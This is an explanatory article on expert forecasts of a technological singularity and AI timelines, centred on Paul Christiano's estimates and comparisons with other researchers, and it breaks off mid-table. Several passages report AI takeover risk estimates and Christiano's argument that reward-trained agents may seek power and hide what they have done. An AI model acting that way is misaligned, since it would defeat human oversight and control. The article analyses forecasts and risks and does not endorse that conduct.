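# The probability of a technological singularity by 2030 and by 2040: what expert forecasters estimate and why

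## What "singularity" means and how to read a dated probability

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence drives technology or the economy forward far faster than at any time in history. Researchers have discussed the idea since the mid-twentieth century, and some have recently begun to attach probabilities to dates. Some well-known estimates come from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend). In 2022 he guessed the chance of a singularity was about 15 percent by 2030 and about 40 percent by 2040.

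Christiano's numbers are for something like an economy that doubles in size every one or two years. Other forecasters use "singularity", or related terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence", for events that could come years earlier. The meaning of a forecast also depends on whether the forecaster assumes that governments and companies will let AI development run at full speed, and "by 2030" can be read in more than one way.

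### From Good to Kurzweil

The mathematician John von Neumann was apparently the first to use "singularity" in this sense. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which life as people knew it could not continue. Von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) added a mechanism by which machines could improve themselves over successive generations. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument does not establish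 how long each generation would take to build the next, or whether the gains would grow or shrink. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the word popular. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) adopted Good's mechanism and concluded that once minds greater than ours drive events, "our models must be discarded". He wrote that science-fiction writers had already run into this problem, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not imagine. Enthusiasts had claimed for decades that thinking machines were thirty years away, so Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

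The inventor Ray Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, and described it to BBC Science Focus in *Here's how strange 2050 will be* as the point "where we no longer have control of AI". He bases the date largely on the falling price of computation. It is roughly when the hardware produced would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The research group AI Impacts objected in its review *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that it is unclear why any particular event should happen at that level of computing power, or why the upheavals Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s would not already count as the singularity. The objection is fair, because a forecast can give a precise date without making clear what is supposed to happen then.

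By 2007 people used the word in such different ways that Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on AI risk, sorted them into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon (Vinge's idea that prediction fails) and the intelligence explosion. People who put numbers on timelines today mostly keep the intelligence explosion but replace accelerating change with the narrower idea of very fast economic growth. That leaves three meanings in use, and they differ considerably in how they could be checked.

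Self-improvement would first speed up research inside AI companies, where outsiders might not see it. No measurement could date a failure of prediction, because that is a fact about the people predicting. Economic growth is much easier to measure. An economy growing at 3 percent a year, roughly the world's recent rate, doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in two years would require growth of 41 percent a year, and doubling in one year would require 100 percent. National accounts would show growth that fast, though with some delay.

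One of these things could happen without the others. The technology writer Ramez Naam expects extremely rapid AI progress but doubts, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), that the self-improvement loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Someone who shares his view could give a low probability to an intelligence explosion and a much higher one to dramatic change.

### The ladder of milestones

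Because terms like "singularity" and "AGI" are defined so loosely, some forecasters now date narrower events. The most detailed set comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record in competitions. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely stops using "AGI" as a measure and keeps it only as a loose name for the whole set of events. The group's definition of an Automated Coder below follows *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and its definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher follows *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

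| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| AGI | AI can do nearly all the cognitive work people do; definitions vary |
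| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work |
| Superintelligence | At virtually all cognitive tasks, AI stands twice as far above the best humans as they stand above the median professional |
| Economic singularity | Output doubles in a year or two, or faster |

The order is approximate, and many people would put AGI and TED-AI on the same rung. Each step up poses a different problem. An AC writes all the code for an experiment, while a SAR must also have what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. The step from AC to SAR could be quick if automated coding greatly speeds up research, or slow if experiments have to wait for scarce chips. Going from TED-AI to an economic singularity requires building factories and power stations,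 dealing with regulation, and giving firms time to reorganise.

So one person can give widely spaced dates for different milestones without contradicting themselves. Around the start of 2026, Lifland's median was the middle of 2032 for AC and the start of 2035 for TED-AI. He gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow AC within a year and a 60 percent chance that it would follow within three. He put AC about a year and a half later than his group's model did, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He put TED-AI about a year and a half earlier than the model did, because it left out the automation of chip development and of the wider economy.

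Which of two forecasters has "shorter timelines" can also depend on the milestone. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster reported expecting AC somewhat sooner than Lifland did and TED-AI somewhat later.

Small changes in wording can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every possible task was 2047. The median date for all human occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two descriptions sound nearly equivalent.

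### Cumulative probability, percentiles, median and mode

A forecast such as "15 percent by 2030" is a cumulative probability. It gives the chance that the event happens at any time up to the stated date, written P(T ≤ t), where T is the date of the event and t is the stated date. This probability cannot fall as t moves later. Christiano's 40 percent by 2040 includes his 15 percent by 2030, so he puts 25 percent on the years between the two dates and 60 percent on a singularity coming after 2040 or never.

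A percentile is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches a given level. The median is the 50th percentile, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Christiano's two numbers from 2022 place his median after 2040, but they are not enough to determine the date. Lifland published three percentiles for AC at the end of 2025: the 10th in mid-2027, the 50th in mid-2032 and the 90th in 2085. His median is five years after the 10th percentile, while the 90th is more than fifty years after the median. Most AI timelines are lopsided in this way because the event cannot happen in the past but can be delayed for a very long time.

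Lopsidedness pulls the median away from the mode, the single most likely year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster in early 2025 gives the following chances:

| Year | Chance in that year | Cumulative chance by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 10% | 13% |
| 2027 | 16% | 29% |
| 2028 | 13% | 42% |
| 2029 | 10% | 52% |
| Later or never | 48% | – |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. The median falls late in 2029. This forecaster still thinks there is a 71 percent chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2027.

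*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Many readers took the title as a prediction of when AGI would arrive. In a note added that November, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Medians had been on record from the start. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz listed them for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than AC, as 2028 for the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for his own company, FutureSearch. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* found the title very odd for that reason. The title was defensible for a story, which has to happen in some year, but it was bound to mislead people who read it as a forecast.

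This confusion later distorted news coverage. When the group released its new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that it had pushed back its prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traced part of the error to comparing the old mode with newer figures of another kind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026. Counting from 2027, the old mode, makes the delay look a year longer than it was. Some articles also used the date the model gives when every input is set to its median value, which was nobody's median forecast. That date can differ noticeably from the median of thousands of runs with randomly drawn inputs. The articles attributed it to Kokotajlo, although the inputs were Lifland's.

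A whole scenario is also far less likely to come true than its headline event, because it includes many other details. Lifland told the podcast AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team chose what it thought most likely on the large questions, then had to fill in details that were each improbable. He recalled giving perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that the AIs in the story end up with.

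Some forecasts don't give a probability. Vinge's "surprised" could mean that he put 20 percent or 2 percent of his probability outside his window. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises the same problem about the AI company Anthropic, whose use of phrases such as "we expect" suggests a probability above one half without committing the company to it.

### Capability, adoption and deliberate slowdown

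The AI Futures Project's model defines TED-AI by capability. A system qualifies if it could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all those jobs at once, since there may not be enough chips to run the copies. TED-AI could therefore exist while most office workers still had their jobs and growth statistics looked normal. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord instead defines a timeline as the time until AI has truly transformative effects on the world. Someone who agreed with the AI Futures Project about every technical question could still give a later date by using Ord's definition.

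The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), adds two more options: the time until humans drop out of AI research and the time until a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Even one person's record can mix such events. The AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians includes a 2020 statement about the point of no return and a 2023 estimate of when AI could automate 99 percent of fully remote jobs. The series still shows how his outlook has changed, but its small movements deserve little weight.

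Forecasts also differ in what they assume. An unconditional forecast allows for anything that may happen, including wars, regulation and voluntary pauses, while a conditional one leaves some of these possibilities out. Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project had not made clear which kind it was giving. Its supplementary material implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Since *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, its forecasts have been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues were assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown when they wrote in November 2026 that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

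Converting such a conditional probability into an unconditional one requires estimating how likely a slowdown is and how much it would delay progress. If the conditional probability is 50 percent, and there is a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that would cut it to 10 percent, the unconditional probability is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10, or 38 percent. Christiano attached no condition to his 2022 guess, so it probably already allows for such delays, and comparing it with the November forecasts without an adjustment exaggerates the difference. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because if governments impose a pause, a missed date will not show that the forecasters were wrong about the technology.

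Finally, "by 2030" can mean by the first day of that year or by the last. When the AI Futures Project plots old medians given only as a year, it places them at the midpoint, so "2030" becomes 2030.5. The choice makes a modest difference to Christiano's guess, because his 25 percent for the decade after 2030 averages 2.5 percentage points a year. But if a forecast puts a third or more of its probability on 2027 alone, the reading of "by 2027" determines whether all of that probability is counted, so "before 2028" is much safer wording. The difference also matters more as the date approaches. In early December 2026, the start of 2030 is about three years away and its end about four.

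## Paul Christiano's 15 percent by 2030 and his later estimates

Since 2022, Christiano has given several public numerical estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. He led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that made modern chatbots practical. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and ran AI safety for the US government, and he joined OpenAI's non-profit board in September 2026. People quote his forecasts partly because of this experience, though he says openly that they are rough guesses.

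### The comment of June 2022

Christiano gave the 15 and 40 percent estimates in a reply to a comment on his June 2022 essay about where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky, whose outlook on AI is much bleaker than his. The commenter had said that their own position was roughly what Christiano would think if he had much shorter timelines. Christiano asked which of his disagreements ought to change in that case, and added the two figures in parentheses for anyone who had not heard them from him before. He said he was "guessing" and gave no derivation.

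Another reader found these figures surprisingly low, because the essay had described transformative AI as more likely to be years than decades away, with a real chance of months, and 40 percent by 2040 sounded to them like decades. Christiano answered that the essay was describing the time between AI having a large impact on the world and having a transformative one. A large impact could mean adding 10 percent to GDP or automating a significant fraction of knowledge work, and he described a transformative impact as "singularity, or 1-2 year doubling times, something like that". In 2022, he said, AI's effect on the world was still very small by this standard.

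His forecast therefore had two stages, a long and uncertain wait until AI had a large impact and a short wait from then until a singularity. If the second wait lasts three years, for example, a singularity by the start of 2030 requires a large impact by the start of 2027. Someone with this view should expect to revise abruptly, because the probability for the next few years stays low until the first signs of that impact appear, and by then most of the wait is over. A sudden jump in their estimates does not by itself show that the earlier ones were badly judged.

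### What shorter timelines would change

The first reader then took up Christiano's question and imagined him putting 50 percent on a singularity by 2030 instead of 15. Most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky would survive, the reader thought, but a good deal else would shift:

- Takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, would look faster and more likely to happen inside a single project.
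- Governments and society would cope less well, so that things would go wrong at an earlier stage, and strategies that depend on policy or coordination would achieve less.
- Researchers would have made less progress on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.
- A really useful warning shot, meaning an accident bad enough to alarm people and small enough to recover from, would be less likely.
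- The probability of catastrophe would be significantly higher.

To show the contrast, the reader described what seemed to be Christiano's median future. In 2035 humans are still in control, at the top of huge bureaucracies of cheap, clever AI systems that lack a few key skills, such as pursuing goals over long periods. Policymakers take the risk seriously because of minor disasters, and there are probably treaties. The field of alignment has had thirteen more years and perhaps ten times as many excellent researchers. The singularity is still at least five years away. The reader thought that world had a better than even chance of turning out well, but did not expect it to come about.

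Some of these shifts follow simply from having fewer years, which leaves less time to do research and pass laws. The faster and more concentrated takeoff follows only if whatever makes AI arrive early also makes it arrive suddenly, and the reader gave no argument for that. Early arrival could even make takeoff slower, because there will be fewer chips to run the AI on.

### The Dyson sphere question, October 2023

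In an October 2023 podcast interview titled *Paul Christiano*, Dwarkesh Patel asked when there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that captures most of its light. Christiano found the wording slightly odd, because building one depends on a civilisation's physical infrastructure as well as its AI. He took a Dyson sphere to mean something like a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and gave the same two numbers as before. He counted to the start of 2030, which he said was six years and three months away.

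He called them "cash numbers" from six or nine months earlier that he had not revisited. The transcript is machine-made, and he almost certainly said "cached", a programmer's word for a stored result that a program reuses without recomputing it. The numbers were older than he remembered, since the same pair was already in the comment of June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Later in the interview he said that the 40 percent probably dated from before ChatGPT or the models behind it.

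Christiano's first reason for the 15 percent was the short time available. For a Dyson sphere by 2030, AI would have to be doing human jobs within about three or four years, by late 2026 or late 2027. He allowed roughly two years after that, which he thought was on the long side compared with other guests on the programme. Once AI could do all human cognitive labour, he thought only weeks or months would remain.

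He then placed himself between two views. One was that AI systems were good at many things and improving so quickly that it was hard to name anything they would not be able to do. The other was that there was not "much proof in principle" of AI doing very useful cognitive work, and so no trend to extend from one year to the next. He also gave weight to the general rule that things take longer than people expect, especially for forecasts of three or four years and less so for forecasts of ten or twenty.

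Patel pressed Christiano on scaling, the practice of training ever larger models on more data. Christiano considered a system with about 100,000 times the effective training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation.) He gave about a 50 percent chance that such a system would be smart enough to do what a human worker does. If it was, he gave a 50 percent chance that companies could put it to work without a lot of "schlep", his word for collecting data for each job, training the system on it and rebuilding the way an office runs. Multiplying the two gives 25 percent. He also wanted to allow for deliberate slowdowns, clumsy deployment and the possibility that nobody would build so large a system within three or four years. Those allowances would have to cut the 25 percent by two fifths to reach his 15 percent.

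This is the closest Christiano came to deriving his estimates. He noticed that the same reasoning would give about 60 percent by 2040 instead of 40, and said he had "no idea" which he would endorse on reflection. He called all the numbers "pretty made up". He expressed these doubts three years ago, and people still quote the 40 percent figure.

The interview gives more detail on what he thought could hold AI back. He worried that language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, learn less from this training as they get stronger. Simply making GPT-4 larger would therefore work only at some very large size. He did not think the remedy required a great new idea, since engineers, he said, have to change some things after any increase of that size.

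Christiano also worried that long tasks would give a model few examples to learn from. A page of text gives it hundreds of chances to predict a word and be corrected, while a month in a job gives it one example of a month's work. In the worst case, he said, the cost of training would rise in proportion to the length of the task, making month-long jobs vastly more expensive to teach than short ones. He still considered this worst case quite plausible.

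Christiano also expected progress to slow eventually. Language modelling had kept up its pace by adding more researchers as the problems got harder, and he thought the field might grow from hundreds of people to tens of thousands before that stopped working. He expected better algorithms to multiply effective compute by perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 by 2040, and scaling to be much faster over the following four or five years than afterwards.

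One of Christiano's arguments supported earlier dates. He had once compared evolved organs with their engineered equivalents, such as leaves with solar panels, and found the engineered versions several orders of magnitude worse. He would not be surprised if machine learning were 1,000 to 10,000 times less efficient at learning than the brain. Training a human-level system would then take around 10²⁷ operations, about fifty times Patel's guess for GPT-4. Christiano thought this was "not so far" away.

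Christiano spread his probability widely and perhaps gave more weight than other forecasters to very strange things happening within the next year. He had more sympathy for people who could not see how it would fail to happen in three years than for those who were sure it would not happen in eight. He said his mind could be changed by the capability of each new generation of models and by growth in the economic value AI produced. He thought both were rough guides and was not sure which was better. The economic measure would become easier to use once systems were doing real jobs, because a forecaster could then extend a trend from one job to the next, but he expected such trends to appear only when the world was already a year or two from what he called "the end of days".

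### The estimates of autumn 2026

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk that humans permanently lose control of AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He wrote that he used these numbers to express subjective beliefs and convey the size of the problem, and that they did not come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates.

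Alongside these estimates, Christiano gave a more explicit argument than any in the earlier exchanges. Once AI does all AI research, the self-improvement loop that Good described can begin, with each advance adding more and better automated researchers. The loop speeds up if these gains outweigh the growing difficulty of making discoveries and the shortage of chips for experiments. Christiano judged the evidence very uncertain but thought it suggested that the gains might be large enough. In that case, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believed the result would be superintelligence.

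OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate its research within 18 months, and Christiano thought this process could easily take anywhere from several months to several years to start. He argued that the danger comes from companies training AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which can give the agents motives to seek power and hide what they have done. He pointed to recent incidents as evidence that this was no longer only theoretical.

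Two months later, he used much stronger language in the Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November. He began with the statement he thought most important, that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, records his definition of a takeover: AI systems that pursue their own goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies developed AI as fast as they could. He hoped governments would reduce the risk by slowing development, but thought it would stay exceptionally high even then.

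On 16 November, he told Patel (2026) in a second podcast interview, *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development did not slow from its current trajectory. By superintelligence he meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He put the risk of a takeover over the same year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. He was speaking as a private citizen, though outsiders cannot tell how far his work at OpenAI has shaped his views.

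Headlines reported the takeover remark as "about 10%", which suggests that his estimate had more than doubled since September. But 4 percent is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent in ratio terms, so he could have said the same thing while still believing 4 percent. The lectures do suggest a real increase. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him as giving "maybe 20 percent" to AI misalignment disrupting ordinary life within a year, whether by killing people, enslaving them or causing collateral damage. That event is broader than a takeover, so the two figures are compatible. The article warrants some caution because it gives the timeframe for the coin flip as "the next year or so", while Wells gives three years.

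Two pieces of news arrived between September and the podcast. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. He also cited a finding by the evaluation group METR that AI progress at Anthropic had accelerated. In his second lecture, he argued that October's advances in mathematics had surpassed those of the previous decade. He then asked what would happen if machine learning advanced the same way, according to Scott (2026) in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*.

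Christiano himself said the main weakness of this analogy is that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. A proof takes little effort to check, while a new training method may need a long and expensive run before anyone knows whether it works. But he also noted that AI companies have made automating their own research a major goal, so the problem will get far more money and attention than mathematics did.

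Christiano's expectations about a slowdown also changed. In 2023 he thought scaling would slow after four or five years, from about 2028. In November 2026 he still thought the current pace could not last forever, but he saw "really no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years and thought another ten years of progress reasonably likely.

Christiano told Patel that he was "generally very happy" with many of his past AI predictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, introduces that remark by conceding that even the people who expected fast progress, himself included, had expected too little. He finds the world Christiano now describes remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, apart from the timing. In his earlier post on timelines, Mowshowitz was less forgiving of that autumn's revisions in general. Many of them seemed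 to him to be late responses to evidence that people should have acted on months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were progressing internally.

The reader of 2022 was largely right. Christiano's timelines shortened and, as the reader had expected, he now sees a higher risk and a world poorly prepared for it. He told Patel that security at the leading companies was too weak, and that their risk assessment was probably not mature enough to notice things going badly wrong. The prediction about warning shots fits less well. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, lists a hack earlier in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, among the subjects of the first lecture, and Christiano said many people had taken October's mathematics as an "extremely alarming warning shot". It is too early to say whether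 these warnings were useful.

### Whether the old and new numbers describe the same event

| Date | Event | Assumption about slowdowns | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Singularity, or output doubling in 1–2 years | None stated | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 |
| October 2023 | AI able to build a Dyson sphere | Allows for them | The same, or perhaps 60% by 2040 |
| September 2026 | Permanent loss of control | Allows for them | 4% in one year, 15% in three |
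| November 2026 | AI takeover | Full speed | About 50% in three years |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence | No slowdown | About 33% in one year |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Allows for them | Nearer 10% than 1% in one year |

Christiano's estimates concern different events and rest on different assumptions. The event he forecast in 2022 would show up in economic statistics, while superintelligence could exist inside one company before it changed the economy. The two 15 percent figures in the table are unrelated. The 2023 interview shows that Christiano deliberately allowed for slowdowns in the older figures, but the one-in-three figure excludes them. Comparing these figures therefore does not show that his forecast rose from 15 percent by 2030 to 33 percent within a year.

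A rough conversion is still possible. If there is an even chance that companies or governments slow development enough to prevent superintelligence by November 2027, the 33 percent estimate for that date falls to about 17 percent. If there is then an 80 percent chance that the economy reaches doubling times of a year or two within the following two years, close to the pace Christiano imagined in 2023, the result is 13 percent by late 2029. Both inputs are invented, and the calculation omits cases in which superintelligence arrives in 2028 or early 2029. Those cases could hardly be negligible. If takeover requires superintelligence, as it does in the scenario he describes, a 50 percent chance of takeover within three years implies at least a 50 percent chance of superintelligence by November 2029 if development is not slowed. To stay at 15 percent for 2030, Christiano would have to think that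 a slowdown was very likely, or that the physical economy would respond much more slowly than he used to believe.

Christiano's estimate of the chance of a singularity by 2030 has probably risen, though his arguments support an increase better than they support any particular figure. The one-in-three figure depends on both the chance that AI research is fully automated within months and the chance that the feedback loop then overcomes the two brakes on it. He has argued for both but has not said how much each contributes, so critics can't easily tell which step to dispute. A reader who agrees about automation but expects a chip shortage to stall the loop could accept nearly everything in his September statement and still arrive at 5 percent. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, treats the interview as a reason to shorten his own timelines, but notes that Christiano took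 care to stress how uncertain timelines are.

In 2023, Christiano complained that there was no demonstration of AI doing very useful intellectual work and no trend to extend. By November 2026, he could point to hundreds of new mathematical results and a measured acceleration in AI development. He had also named economic value as something to watch, but the signs there were less clear. In part of his second interview with Patel, they discuss why AI revenue growth was slowing when AI progress had apparently doubled in speed.

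## How alignment researchers' probabilities compare

Christiano is one of a few researchers and writers who publish numerical forecasts of AI timelines and revise them in public. Many revised theirs in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before. Their latest forecasts seem to range from superintelligence in 2027 to full automation in 2040. Much of that range comes from people forecasting different events, but one serious disagreement remains among forecasts of the same event.

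### The latest numbers

The AI Futures Project's joint forecast of 10 November was that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. On 27 November, Kokotajlo gave his own estimate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, but said it might take until 2028 or 2029. Erdil put the probability of a software-only singularity, in which the self-improvement loop runs on a roughly fixed stock of chips, at 10 to 20 percent over three years. His median for full automation is 2040.

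Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. He kept to that date eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reply to readers who disagreed.

Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project has gone slightly too far. He puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

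Two well-known forecasts are older than the METR report. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, estimated a little under a 30 percent chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028 in the group's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026). His previous estimate was about 15 percent, and he warned that his guesses tended to shift when he reconsidered them. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, set out his views in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* in June. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs.

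Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its report and did not see the unredacted version. The headline result of her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) is that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That result is the output of a calculation and should not be treated as her probability when comparing researchers' estimates.

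| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Probability or median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | June 2022 | Singularity, or output doubling in 1–2 years | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | None stated |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 33% within a year | No slowdown |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
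| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly over 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No slowdown |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | Expected by 2030 | None stated |
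| Erdil | November 2026 | Software-only singularity | 10–20% within three years | None stated |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, by naive extrapolation | Acceleration compounds |
| Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None stated |
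| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by end of 2028 | None stated |

Second-hand reports of these estimates quickly become inaccurate. In his written introduction to the debate, Patel says Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50 percent, of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil himself gave a range, for a period almost a year longer, and was estimating the chance of the feedback loop itself. Patel also writes that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". But Kokotajlo gave only slightly better than even odds that AI research would be automated in 2027, and he expects superintelligence to come after that, so his probability of superintelligence in 2027 cannot be much above one half.

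### Which numbers refer to the same thing

The estimates are most comparable on automated AI research. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Mowshowitz all discuss 2027. Lifland and Mowshowitz also use the same milestone and assume no slowdown. Their estimates fall on either side of 50 percent but may differ by only ten or twenty percentage points.

Greenblatt's milestone is close to a SAR but probably somewhat harder to reach. A company might prefer AI researchers to the best human team and still gain something by keeping a few people. It would then have a SAR without full automation. Greenblatt's number is far lower than the others, but he gave it seven months earlier, so it is fairer to compare it with Kokotajlo's position in August. Lifland and colleagues give that position as a 50 percent chance of a SAR before 2029. Greenblatt's forecast has the same deadline, so the two were about twenty points apart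 before the METR report.

Christiano's one-in-three probability of superintelligence is just below the AI Futures Project's range of 35 to 65 percent for expert-level AI (TED-AI). Superintelligence is a harder milestone, and his deadline is about six weeks earlier, so someone at the lower end of the group's range could easily agree with him. Patel's "superintelligence" is essentially TED-AI. Alexander's AGI is also close to TED-AI, because the group's working test for TED-AI is the ability to automate 95 percent of remote jobs.

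Forecasts for other dates only set limits on the probabilities for 2030. Anyone who gives TED-AI at least 35 percent before 2028 must give it at least as much by 2030. By the same reasoning, Kokotajlo's probability of expert-beating AI by 2030 is above 50 percent, if Patel reports him correctly. Alexander's probability of AGI by 2030 is between 25 and 50 percent. Greenblatt's April forecast implies a probability of nearly 30 percent or more that AI research will be automated by 2030. Erdil's median implies a probability below 50 percent for full automation by 2030, and his estimate of 10 to 20 percent covers only the software route, up to late 2029. Patel names the year but gives no percentage.

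Fewer people have given useful estimates for 2040. Christiano gave a 40 percent probability of a singularity by then, and wondered in 2023 whether it should be 60 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and Alexander's figures put the probability of AGI by that year between 50 and 75 percent. The November forecasts give only a minimum probability for 2040.

Almost none of these estimates concern an economy that doubles in a year or two. Alexander comes closest, because he also estimated the gap between AGI and an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. He gives a 25 percent chance that this gap is under 2 years, 50 percent that it is under 10 and 75 percent that it is under 50. His median date for the more advanced AI can't be calculated by adding his median gap to his median date for AGI, which would give 2044,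 because the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians.

His figures allow any probability from 0 to 75 percent for such an AI by 2040. It could be zero if a long gap followed every early AGI, and could reach 75 percent if short enough gaps followed both early and middling AGI dates. His actual estimate is presumably well inside that range. He thinks self-improvement could both bring AGI forward and shorten the gap after it, so early dates and short gaps should tend to go together. In his "modal", or single most likely, scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and economic output "goes vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s. That puts something like Christiano's singularity around 2040, though he gives no probability for the scenario.

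### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts since 2018

Kokotajlo and Lifland have documented their changes of mind unusually fully. The table gives their medians for AGI, which since 2025 has meant TED-AI. Kokotajlo's first two entries are inferred from forecasts he made on Metaculus, a forecasting website, where he gave human-level machine intelligence by 2040 a probability of 30 percent in 2018 and 40 percent in early 2020. The April 2026 entries apply the shift of about a year and a half that both men reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

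| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | About 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | About 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
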